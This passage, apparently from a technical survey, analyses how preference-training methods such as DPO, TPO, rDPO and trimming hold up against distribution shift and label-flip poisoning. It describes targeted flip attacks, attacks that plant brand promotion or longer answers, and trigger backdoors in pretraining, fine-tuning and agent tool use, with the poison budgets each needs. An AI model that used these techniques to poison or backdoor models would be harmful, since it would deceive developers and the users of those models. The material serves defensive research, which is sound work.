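The label radius doesn't need a search, because the worst case has an exact formula. Let *M* be the margin, the quantity β log(*q*(*y_w*)/*q*(*y_l*)) in the DPO loss. It is positive if the model agrees with the recorded label. The DPO loss is φ(*M*) = log(1 + e^(−*M*)), and it becomes φ(−*M*) if the label is reversed. If the opponent reverses the label with probability ε, the expected loss is

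$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(M)+\varepsilon\,\varphi(-M)=\varphi(M)+\varepsilon M$$

because φ(−*M*) − φ(*M*) = *M*. For a positive margin, the opponent does most harm by setting ε to *r*. For a negative margin, reversing the label would lower the loss, so the opponent sets ε to 0. The robust loss is therefore

$$\varphi(M)+r\,\max(M,0)$$

The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as *M* grows, so training always favours more confidence in the recorded label. In TPO, the slope for positive margins is *r* − 1/(1 + e^*M*), which reaches zero at

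$$M^\star=\log\frac{1-r}{r}$$

For *r* = 0.1, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2, and the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 90%. For *r* = 0.2, the best margin is about 1.4 and the probability is 80%. At *r* = 0.5, the best margin is 0, so the model gives both answers equal probability.

### How TPO handles simulated shifts

Jian and Yang tested TPO on a benchmark made from the Emotion dataset, a collection of short English social-media texts with emotion labels. A language model received the first four tokens (words or parts of words) of a text and wrote eight continuations. A reward model, rather than human raters, then scored each continuation, with a weight of 0.2 on anger and 0.8 on fear. The highest- and lowest-scoring continuations became the preferred and rejected answers.

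They simulated four kinds of change at test time:

- **Groups:** the six groups, which an algorithm had formed by clustering similar texts, became equally common.
- **Prompts:** a synonym replaced at most one word in each prompt.
- **Preferences:** the weights on anger and fear switched to 0.8 and 0.2.
- **Combined:** all three changes happened together.

The table shows how often each trained model ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the accuracy for the worst-served group, both in per cent.

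| Test data | Qwen 0.5B: DPO | Qwen 0.5B: WDPO | Qwen 0.5B: TPO | Llama 1B: DPO | Llama 1B: WDPO | Llama 1B: TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.9 / 77.8 | 84.9 / 84.1 | 87.0 / 85.1 | 88.8 / 86.2 | 87.5 / 84.2 | 90.6 / 87.6 |
| Groups | 81.8 / 76.2 | 82.7 / 78.9 | 84.6 / 81.7 | 88.2 / 83.4 | 87.2 / 80.9 | 89.1 / 83.5 |
| Prompts | 83.2 / 77.0 | 85.1 / 82.2 | 85.5 / 82.6 | 87.8 / 85.4 | 87.8 / 85.8 | 89.1 / 86.7 |
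| Preferences | 82.9 / 78.2 | 84.0 / 81.5 | 85.4 / 82.3 | 86.9 / 81.4 | 85.3 / 79.7 | 88.3 / 81.3 |
| Combined | 82.6 / 76.4 | 84.2 / 78.8 | 85.3 / 79.9 | 87.4 / 82.6 | 86.7 / 81.2 | 88.3 / 83.2 |

TPO had the best average accuracy in every row. On the small Qwen model, it raised the worst group's accuracy by 4.7 points over DPO, averaged across the four shifts. On the Llama model the gain was less than half a point, and WDPO never beat DPO on average accuracy. Some worst-group results varied across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points. Tests on three-billion-parameter versions of both models strengthen the case for TPO, since average accuracy under shift rose by 4.0 points for Qwen and 5.2 for Llama.

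The changes in criteria were fairly mild. Switching the weights on anger and fear lowered ordinary DPO's performance by only two to four points, so the old and new criteria must have agreed on most pairs. But the change in groups was larger than TPO's guarantee covered. Moving from the training shares to six equal groups requires a shift of about 0.32 in total variation, and Jian and Yang tried no group radius above 0.2. TPO's improvement there is therefore good experimental evidence, but it doesn't follow from the theory.

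It is also unclear which protection was responsible for the result. On Qwen, a version with only the prompt radius switched on averaged 85.0% under the change in preferences, while a version with only the label radius averaged 83.3%. Smoothing the model's responses to wording apparently helped more with the change in preferences than the label radius, which was meant for it.

### When the training labels are false

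Jian and Yang also flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels, leaving the validation and test data clean. One version of the attack flipped random pairs, and the other flipped the pairs with the largest gap between the two answers' scores, reversing the clearest preferences first. They compared TPO with ordinary DPO and with two methods for noisy labels: rDPO, which corrects for an assumed rate of random flips, and Dr.DPO, which applies DRO to unreliable pairs.

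Every method lost accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. rDPO did best against random flips, as its design would suggest. Dr.DPO did well against large-margin flips at low rates, but TPO did best at higher rates. TPO also generally beat ordinary DPO under random flips. A method for natural shift can therefore reduce the damage from false labels, and Jian and Yang suggest that TPO does so by penalising overconfidence.

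This help came from the label radius alone, because Jian and Yang had switched off the protections for groups and prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the full method behaves on poisoned data, where raters might also manipulate group weights. Jian and Yang chose the radius using clean validation data, which a developer under attack may not have. They measured average accuracy, so a small attack on a single topic could have succeeded without showing up in the results.

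The formula for the label term also shows why its protection is limited. The penalty applies only where the model ranks the two answers the same way as the label. If the model scores the honest answer higher by a margin of 1, setting *r* to 0.1 lowers the weight of a correct record from 0.27 to 0.17 but leaves the weight of a flipped record at 0.73.

Suppose many people judge the same pair and all the honest ones prefer A. If saboteurs flip 20% of the verdicts, ordinary DPO would learn an 80% preference for A and TPO a 72% preference. If they flip 60%, DPO would learn a 60% preference for B and TPO a 54% preference. TPO makes the model less confident in the majority verdict, whether or not that verdict is honest.

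### A ball centred on poisoned data

DRO limits the average loss for every distribution inside a ball centred on the developer's data. If saboteurs have altered those data, the guarantee covers honest users only if their distribution still lies inside the ball. Li and colleagues identify this condition in earlier methods that try to allow for contamination by enlarging the set, and add that the resulting guarantees can worsen as the number of dimensions grows. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another survey, points out that the type of set matters as well as its radius, and that preference labels can be systematically wrong.

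If saboteurs replace 2% of the records and users later shift by 0.1 in total variation, a radius of 0.12 is always enough to include the later users' distribution. But training won't necessarily find that distribution. In the ten-ratings example with a fake 10, the honest distribution is 0.1 away from the observed one, and the set for DRO with a cap of two includes it. DRO's guarantee of a loss of at most 16 therefore holds, but its setting of 2 is still further from what everyone wants than the ordinary mean is.

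A limit on average loss also does little to limit the loss on a small topic. If saboteurs flip all twenty comparisons about one medicine in a set of 1,000, the honest distribution is only 0.02 away from the sabotaged one. A model that learns the false preferences might have a loss of 3 on each of the twenty honest comparisons, which would add only 0.06 to the average loss over the whole set.

There may be no radius large enough for KLDPO. Under the definition Blanchet and colleagues give, KL divergence and similar measures are infinite if a distribution contains records that the observed data lack. Once all twenty labels are false, reweighting the records can't recover the honest labels. Total variation allows for unseen records in principle, but the algorithm Mandal and colleagues use only reweights the comparisons in each batch, so it can't recover them either.

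TPO's label radius, *r*, allows labels to change, but the honest preference may be too far from the recorded label to fall within it. Suppose 73% of people prefer A and the only recorded label favours B. The honest probability of A is 0.73 and the recorded one is 0, so *r* would have to be at least 0.73. Whenever a label contradicts the honest majority, the necessary radius is above 0.5. At that radius TPO's best margin is 0. The same radius applies to every pair in the group, so the model would avoid learning from the false label only by learning nothing from the honest labels either.

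WDPO's penalty approximates the worst case for a radius on the order of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of records. That is about 0.01 for 10,000 records and 0.001 for a million. If saboteurs move 1% of the records by one unit each, the honest distribution can be up to 0.1 away from the collected data in the version of the Wasserstein distance that WDPO uses, regardless of how many records there are. Collecting more data with the same share of false records therefore shrinks the radius for which the approximation holds without bringing the honest distribution any closer.

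Larger radii can also reduce accuracy when nobody has poisoned the data. Jian and Yang's heaviest attack flipped 40% of the labels, so a total-variation radius of 0.4 would be enough to include the honest distribution. But the average accuracy of the reward model that Mandal and colleagues trained fell from 72.9% at a radius of 0.2 to 61.0% at 0.4 and 46.4% at 1.0, which is worse than guessing. Jian and Yang also found that too large a label radius reduced accuracy.

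The effect on accuracy depends on the training method, however. When Mandal and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO, a radius of 0.4 raised accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset from 61.1% to 64.4% and lowered it slightly on another, from 69.2% to 68.5%. A developer using that method could choose a larger ball, but the training would still prepare the model for the worst distribution in it, which may not be the honest one.

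## Robust training methods tested against chosen label flips

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether methods built for random noise or natural shift also work against an attacker. They flipped 30% of the labels in a preference dataset and trained with each method on the result, varying only how they chose which labels to flip. The method that did best against random flips did worst against targeted ones. Two methods designed for natural shift came closest to withstanding the targeted attack, but they also departed from the ordinary result on data that had not been attacked.

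### Why each flip has a fixed effect

The experiments use a log-linear policy, which is far simpler than a full chatbot. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features. An answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Training adjusts only the weights, θ.

Let *v* be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. The margin *M* in the DPO loss is then β(θ − θ_ref)·*v*, where θ_ref holds the starting weights. A correct record moves the weights along *v* with strength βσ(−*M*), and a flipped record moves them the opposite way with strength βσ(*M*). In the egg example, with the model one point ahead on the short answer, these strengths were 0.27 and 0.73 (taking β as 1). Flipping the record therefore changes the step by 0.27 + 0.73 = 1. If the model is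 three points ahead, the strengths are 0.05 and 0.95, which also add up to 1. Since σ(−*M*) + σ(*M*) is always 1, a flip changes the record's gradient *g* by the same vector at every stage of training:

$$g_{\text{flipped}} - g = \beta v$$

The length of this vector is the pair's impact, which anyone with the data and the features can calculate before training. In a neural network that also learns its features, a flip still has a definite effect at any moment, but that effect changes during training.

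In an earlier paper from May 2026, Yang and colleagues used this fact to design attacks. The attacker chooses the weights the developer should end up with and calculates how the honest data would pull training away from them. If the flips add an equal and opposite pull, training settles at the chosen weights. The attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose fixed vectors add up to that opposing pull, and can search for one without running the training. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but approximate searches can succeed. In a test on 50 real comparisons, where the researchers had made sure that seven flips would be enough, both of their search methods found exactly those seven.

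Because the features are scaled, one flip can contribute a vector of length at most 2β, so an attacker needs at least *G*/(2β) flips to cancel a pull of length *G*. If the vectors point in many different directions, they reinforce each other less and the attacker needs more flips. The earlier paper also gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach its target.

### The same data, flipped in three ways

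To compare defences, Yang and colleagues used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset derived from Reddit. Each answer had 384 features. They flipped 48,000 labels, which they call a severe stress test rather than an estimate of how common attacks are.

One version of the data had flipped labels on randomly chosen pairs, and another had them on the pairs with the highest impact. In the targeted version, the flips were chosen as a set, using one of the search methods from the earlier paper, to steer training towards a particular policy. This target was as far from the starting point as the honestly trained policy, but in the opposite direction.

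They measured success by a policy's distance from the one that plain DPO learns from the clean data. For each of 5,000 held-out prompts, they assembled 100 candidate answers and calculated the KL divergence between the probabilities the two policies gave those answers. A divergence of zero means that the policies agree. An answer drawn from the clean policy is typically about 10% less likely under the other policy at a divergence of 0.1, 25% less likely at 0.289, and 66% less likely at 1.079. The divergence does not measure answer quality.

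| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO, regularised | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO (noise correction) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
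| Trimming, regularised | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Regularised methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The random column averages ten sets of flips, and the targeted column uses one. The table overstates how well rDPO and trimming work, because both need an estimate of how many labels are false and the researchers supplied the true figure, including zero when there was no attack.

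### A correction that amplifies chosen flips

The noise correction comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. They assume that each label has the same known probability ε, below one half, of being reversed. With φ(*M*) as the ordinary DPO loss, their loss is

$$\hat{L}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(M)-\varepsilon\,\varphi(-M)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\varphi(M)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,M$$

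The second form follows from φ(−*M*) = φ(*M*) + *M*. At ε = 0.3, the correction subtracts 0.75*M*. If the model is again one point ahead on the honest answer, the corrected loss is −0.44 for a correct record and 2.06 for a flipped one. In a mixture of 70% correct and 30% flipped records, these average 0.31, which is the ordinary loss of a correct record. Over many random flips, the correction restores the loss that clean data would have given.

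It does so by adding 0.75 to the strength of every record's pull, so a correct record goes from 0.27 to 1.02 and a flipped one from 0.73 to 1.48. If the flips are random, the correct records outnumber the flipped ones everywhere and the extra strength helps on balance. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that updates on flipped records become "more aggressive in the wrong direction". In their test, a model learned to write positive film reviews from preferences with 40% of the labels flipped at random. With their method it reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean data, while plain DPO on the flipped data reached 0.88.

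An attacker can keep flips a minority of all labels and still make them the majority on the pairs they target. In the earlier example, where saboteurs flipped 60% of the verdicts on one pair, plain DPO learned a 60% preference for B, which no honest rater preferred. The noise correction with ε at 0.3 raises this to 75%. Once the saboteurs flip more than 70% of the verdicts, the corrected loss has no minimum, and training pushes the model towards B for as long as it runs. TPO's label term has the opposite sign, so it penalizes confidence, which the noise correction rewards.

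The results of the targeted attack fit this. The attacker's target was 40.3 units from the clean policy, measured by the distance between their weights. Plain DPO ended 30.7 units from the clean policy, while rDPO and Dr.DPO ended 54 to 58 units from it. Yang and colleagues attribute rDPO's failure to its assumption that flips are independent, which a fixed, chosen set of flips violates.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes correcting for label flips with a separate flip probability for each pair, rather than one rate for the whole dataset. A pair with an estimated probability of 0.5 drops out of training, and above 0.5 training can reverse the recorded preference. This could undo a concentrated attack if the estimates were good, but if an attacker could distort them, the method might reverse honest labels instead.

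### Dr.DPO and the records that look easy

The Dr.DPO formula selects the nearby distribution in which the recorded preferences are most likely, which is where the loss is lowest. This makes Dr.DPO one of the "min-min" methods of robust statistics. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, instead describe it as distributionally robust and say that it optimises against the worst case, where the loss would be highest.

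Each record gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp(-\ell/\beta')$$

where ℓ is its DPO loss and β′ controls how strongly the weights favour easy records. Wu and colleagues give an example with one correct record, whose loss is 0.1, and one flipped record, whose loss is 1.0. With β′ at 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0, so the flipped record disappears from training. KLDPO would do the reverse.

The example assumes that the model already finds the correct record easier. With the default β′ of 1, which Yang and colleagues also used, a correct and a flipped verdict on the same pair influence the model equally, because the new weights exactly offset plain DPO's stronger reaction to records that contradict the model. The model then learns an almost certain preference for whichever verdict is more common, so Dr.DPO would learn to prefer B from the pair with 60% of its verdicts flipped. In a targeted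 attack, the flips all push the model in one direction. As it moves, the flipped records become easy and the honest records that oppose them become hard. Yang and colleagues point out that the weighting can then favour the poisoned data.

Wu and colleagues tested Dr.DPO only on random flips. With 40% of the labels flipped in a large set of conversations, it ranked 58.8% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 57.1% for rDPO and 55.2% for plain DPO. Yet under random flips in the later comparison, Dr.DPO was twice as far from the clean policy as plain DPO. Both results can hold because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks higher, while distance also depends on how much higher the model ranks it.

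A newer method carries the idea of discounting implausible records further. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, want a record's influence to fall to zero as the model comes to contradict it completely. Plain DPO does not do this, because the pull of a contradicted record rises towards 1, and under the noise correction with ε at 0.3 it rises towards 1.75. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the pull by a power of the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, so the influence vanishes. (They say that Dr.DPO lacks this property too, but with the weights that Wu and colleagues give, the pull of a single contradicted record does shrink towards zero.)

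Hölder-DPO's guarantee assumes that a model trained on clean data would assign the flipped labels extremely low probability. This is false for close calls. If 55% of people prefer A, a good model gives the flipped label a probability of 45%. A developer also doesn't have the clean model, only one that is learning from contaminated data. Yang and colleagues did not include Hölder-DPO in their comparison, but Dr.DPO's result is a reason for caution about it, since both methods give less weight to labels that the current model rates as improbable.

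### Do the methods for natural shift resist the attack?

The label flips had little effect on WDPO and KLDPO, which Xu and colleagues designed for preferences that shift after training. Between no attack and the targeted attack, WDPO's distance from the clean policy rose from 0.096 to 0.103 and KLDPO's from 0.089 to 0.107, while plain DPO's rose from 0 to 0.289. Under that attack, both ended much closer to the clean policy than plain DPO did, and slightly closer than regularised trimming, the best of the purpose-built defences.

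Most of the distance was already there when no labels were flipped, so the explanation may be that these methods learn less from any data. Yang and colleagues say only that the methods modify training even on clean data and are not designed to find or remove flipped labels. The rest of the explanation is a fairly strong inference from the formulas.

In a log-linear model, WDPO's penalty on sensitivity to wording becomes a multiple of the squared distance from the starting weights, so it acts much like the penalty in regularised DPO. In the experiment, WDPO's multiplier is 0.005 when training starts, ten times the 0.0005 in regularised DPO. The table shows a milder version of the same pattern for regularised DPO, which gains more from honest data than WDPO does and loses more from the attack.

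KLDPO probably stays near its starting point for a different reason. Before training, every record has the same loss. Once training lowers the loss on some records and raises it on others, KLDPO gives much more weight to those whose loss rose. At the experiment's setting, a record with a loss 0.1 above the average gets about seven times the weight of an average one. Records that a training step makes worse, whether their labels are honest or false, therefore strongly counteract that step even when it helps most of the data.

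Staying near the starting weights worked well in this experiment. The clean policy lay about 20 units from them, half its distance from its mirror image. Under the targeted attack, regularised trimming finished 21.2 units from the clean policy, so by that measure a developer who skipped DPO would have done slightly better. The starting weights were also better than a real developer could count on, because Yang and colleagues had trained them on the same pairs before flipping any labels. If an attacker had already poisoned the data behind the starting model, a method that stays close to that model would preserve the damage.

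WDPO and KLDPO reduced the effect of the attack, much as TPO did when Jian and Yang trained it on flipped labels. The likely cause in both cases is general caution, which also makes honest raters' judgements move the model less. Two policies at a distance of 0.1 may not be equally harmful, because one may have learned too little on every topic while the other has learned something false about one of them.

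### Removing the pairs an attacker could use best

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called Trim-*K*. It ranks all *N* pairs by impact and removes the top *K*, without trying to work out which labels are false. *K* is the developer's upper limit on the number of flips. A flip reverses the direction of *v* but leaves its length unchanged, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't alter the ranking. A softer version keeps the high-impact pairs but gives them less weight.

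The defence comes with a guarantee. If the attacker has flipped at most *K* labels, the error in the average gradient is no greater than

$$B+\frac{K}{N-K}\,\delta$$

where δ is the highest impact among the pairs that remain. The first term, *B*, is the error from throwing away *K* pairs even if all the labels are honest. The second covers the worst case for the rest, in which every flip has survived the trimming and has an impact of δ. With 48,000 flips among 160,000 pairs, the second term is 0.43δ. Dividing the whole bound by a measure of how sharply the loss curves gives a limit on the distance between the final weights and the clean ones. The limit holds however long training lasts, provided that the weights stay within a bounded region, and even if the attacker knows about the defence. But the curvature can be very small, which makes the limit very large.

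The guarantee doesn't prove that trimming is better than no defence. Without trimming, *K* flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the *K* highest impacts divided by *N*. The general formula that Yang and colleagues prove for *B* is larger than that. Trimming can still do better in practice if *B* turns out to be small. Yang and colleagues state that their bounds do not rank the methods.

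In the experiments, the benefit of trimming depended on which pairs the attacker chose. When the attacker flipped the 48,000 pairs with the highest impact, trimming removed all of them. The remaining distance of 0.018 came from discarding data, and trimming a clean dataset by the same amount produced the same distance. This is the best case for the defence because the attacker and defender use the same ranking.

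The targeted attack chose flips for their combined direction, and trimming removed only 42% of them. The other 27,768 flips made up about a quarter of the remaining data, and trimming discarded an equal number of high-impact honest pairs instead. Although the removed flips accounted for 59% of the attack's total impact, trimming produced a distance of 0.335, worse than plain DPO's 0.289. Soft trimming did little better, at 0.320.

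Adding regularisation to trimming reduced the distance to 0.118. Most of the improvement came from the regularisation, which reduced the distance to 0.130 without any trimming. Under attack, ranking the pairs by impact also helped. In all ten random selections tested, removing the same number of pairs at random left the regularised model further from the clean policy than removing the highest-impact pairs did. On clean data and under random flips, random removal was better.

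The developer also has to choose *K*. If it is lower than the true number of flips, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, trimming discards honest data needlessly. Yang and colleagues tested different values of *K* on smaller samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets, in which a targeted attack had flipped 20% of the labels. They picked the *K* that came closest to the clean policy on held-out pairs, which no real defender could do. Without regularisation, the best choice in eight of nine runs was to trim nothing. With regularisation, it was usually to trim 32%, the most they tried. The best *K* is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels are false.

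### How far the results carry

Few raters would have anything like the power of the attacker in this experiment, who could read all 160,000 comparisons, knew the features, the starting weights and the policy that honest training would produce, and could flip nearly a third of the labels. When Yang and colleagues let the attacker flip only 5% of the labels on the three smaller datasets, every regularised method ended further from the clean policy than undefended DPO did. They did not include WDPO or KLDPO in that test, so the evidence that these two methods withstand targeted flips comes from one dataset, one set of flips and one setting for each method.

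The policy had only 384 adjustable weights. In 35,256 of the training pairs, more than a fifth, the two answers had identical features, so flipping the label had no effect. The frozen model read at most 256 tokens of each prompt and answer combined, and in these pairs a long prompt had probably reached that limit before either answer began.

In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network. At a 30% budget, the order of the methods was the same as before. Plain DPO had a distance of 0.213, trimming 0.297, regularised DPO 0.141 and regularised trimming 0.115. Each pair's impact now changed during training, and recalculating the ranking every 500 steps reduced the distance for regularised trimming to 0.106. The network still used frozen features, and the guarantee for trimming does not extend to it.

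The target also limits what the test can show. It is a mirror image of the clean policy, so it reverses what the model would have learned on every topic at once. This is closer to general sabotage than to planting a single false belief. An attacker with a narrower aim would have to counteract less of the clean labels' influence and so might need far fewer flips. As in the TPO test, an average could hide the damage from such an attack.

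## A few poisoned comparisons in a training set

Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who could flip nearly a third of the comparisons in a dataset and wanted to reverse everything the model would have learned. A single annotator, or a supplier of one batch of data, controls much less but may also have a narrower goal, such as making a chatbot speak well of one product. In experiments since 2023, poisoning a few per cent of a preference dataset has often been enough to achieve such a goal, and sometimes half a per cent has been enough.

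How hard an attack is depends partly on what the attacker can change. An annotator can usually decide only which of two given answers to mark as better. A supplier, or anyone who can add to a public dataset that developers download, can also write the answers.

### Two thousand pairs about one company

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can write answers and wants a chatbot to mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, and to praise or criticise it. They poisoned two public datasets, Stanford Human Preferences and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons between chatbot replies. They added 2,000 pairs of their own to the 43,835 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, an increase of 4.6%.

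In the version that promotes Coca-Cola, an answer that praised the company beat an ordinary poor answer in half of the new pairs. The other half penalised answers that criticised it. Without this second half, the reward model learned to favour any mention of the company, including hostile ones.

The poisoned reward models agreed with honest raters on 71.8% of ordinary test pairs, exactly as often as the clean model. But when a planted answer was paired with the answer honest raters had preferred, the clean model scored the planted one higher 22% of the time and the poisoned models 88%, averaged over all the targets. The effect also extended to similar names. When Pepsi replaced Coca-Cola in the planted answers, the reward model poisoned in favour of Coca-Cola still scored them higher 86% of the time.

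Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained a chatbot in rounds. In each round, it wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the chatbot learned to imitate the picks. Before the first round, it had learned from example answers that included some of the planted ones, and 8% of its top-ranked answers praised Coca-Cola. That share rose to 56%, 97% and 99.9% over the next three rounds.

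By the researchers' criteria, 18 of 24 such attacks succeeded. Criticism was harder to plant than praise. After three rounds on HH-RLHF, only 0.6% of answers criticised Pfizer. The successful attacks often affected so many answers that readers would soon notice, as with a chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in every answer. The reward model's accuracy did not reveal the attacks.

### An annotator who can only choose labels

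Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, limited the attacker to flipping labels. The attacker's goal was to make the model give longer answers, which cost users more where a company charges by the token. Their method, RankPoison, flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset. It chose pairs where the flip would strongly reward length but do little to disturb the safety preferences.

After training, the average answer had 86 tokens instead of 63, and 73% of answers were longer than the unpoisoned model's. Only 57% were longer when the researchers instead picked 5% at random from the pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Random selection also did more visible damage, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, while RankPoison raised it to 9.9%. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell only from 69.9% to 69.0% under RankPoison. Choosing the flips carefully therefore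 made the attack stronger and harder to notice, but it required access to the whole dataset, which one annotator among many would not have.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for the smallest number of flips that has the same effect. Their analysis assumes a reward model with fixed features. Suppose the only feature is length. Flipping one pair whose answers differ by 200 words then does as much as flipping two pairs whose answers differ by 100 words each. More generally, if there are *N* pairs and *n* features, the labels affect the trained model only through *n* totals. An attacker can replace one set of label changes, ζ_A, with the cheapest set, ζ, that leaves those totals the same:

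$$\min_{\zeta}\ \lVert\zeta\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi\zeta_A$$

Here Φ holds the feature differences of all the pairs. Ordinary optimisation software can solve this, but savings are possible only if *N* is much larger than *n*. On artificial data, savings appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

Kusaka and colleagues applied the method to RankPoison attacks on three language models. On the full HH-RLHF dataset of 160,800 pairs, it cut the number of flips by 20–30%, at best from about 8,000 to 5,600. On a dataset of 73,907 pairs, it cut them by 8–13%. It made no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, because the models had more features than the dataset had training pairs. Using fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. For the smallest model on HH-RLHF, the original flips made answers 55% longer on average, and the reduced set made them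 27% longer.

This analysis also implies that a reward model with richer fixed features takes more flips to steer towards a given target. This protection may not hold if the model learns its features during training, as large models usually do, because in the worst case such a model takes far fewer flips to steer.

### How the effect grows with the poison

Many attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger word or phrase. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to plant backdoors in 21 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF so that a short everyday question at the end of a prompt would make the model mention a chosen name, such as Tesla.

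After DPO training, the trigger raised the frequency of the chosen names by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The average rise was 8 points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model and 78 in the largest, while in the Yi-1.5 family it fell from 2.3 points to 0.7 as model size increased.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poison, *r*, and fitted the frequency of the name, *f*, with

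$$\log f = a\,r+b$$

For Tesla and the model Qwen-1.5-14B, *a* is 154 and *b* is −7.36, so each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.7. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but under their formula 0.1% of poison would raise mentions only from 0.06% to 0.07%. The formula also fits the data only roughly. At 3% of poison it gives a frequency of about 6%, whereas mentions rose by 65 percentage points in the main experiment with the same model and name. Shortly before 5%, the predicted frequency exceeds 100%.

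Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) needed less poisoned data. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, they used DPO and a dataset of 42,537 pairs. The trigger was meant to produce harmful answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B reached 3.42 after five passes through the data when the researchers poisoned the 0.5% of pairs (about 212) with the most influence on training. They had to poison 4% of the data to reach 3.43 with pairs chosen at random.

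The attack on DPO needed less poison than an earlier study had found necessary for RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, where the minimum was 4% of the data. But DPO needed about as much when the poisoned pairs were picked at random, so the reduction came from choosing them well, which had not helped in the PPO study. To choose them, the attacker first had to train a model on the clean data. The most influential pairs for Llama were also almost entirely different from those for the other two models tested, so an attacker who guessed the wrong model would lose much of the advantage. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poison, and poisoning 25% of the data with well-chosen pairs did about as much as poisoning 50% at random.

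A theoretical comparison by Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, seems to favour DPO. They calculate how many pairs an attacker must add to *n̄* honest ones so that training produces a chosen policy. For DPO with a log-linear policy, the number is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\left(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2-\bar n$$

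where θ† holds the attacker's target weights, θ_ref the starting weights, λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the start, and ε′ is the attacker's tolerance for error. For RLHF with a separate reward model they prove a ceiling, a number of pairs that is always enough, and it grows in proportion to *n̄*. Comparing the two, they infer that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model.

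The comparison is of little use for large datasets, because the DPO formula for the minimum number of poisoned pairs subtracts the number of honest pairs. With 42,537 honest pairs, the minimum is negative unless λ times the squared distance exceeds about 12,000. A negative minimum excludes no attack size, so the theory is compatible with an attack that needs only 212 pairs.

A model can also learn a poisoned preference without fully reflecting it in the answers it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models with DPO on HH-RLHF, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. Both learned to rank the attacker's answer higher on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. Attack results based only on rankings may therefore overstate the danger to users.

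### The number of bad examples or their share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that lowering the percentage of poisoned data by adding honest data does not prevent poisoning in two other stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

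The second stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Here the backdoor made a Llama model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000, probably because clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so adding more does not counteract the poisoned ones. An attack on a common topic lacks this advantage, because honest judgements on the same topic work against it.

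More recent work also shows that the number of poisoned examples matters, but that no single threshold applies. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make an AI agent secretly use a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held the number fixed and changed only which examples were poisoned. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80%, so a developer can't judge the danger from the number alone.

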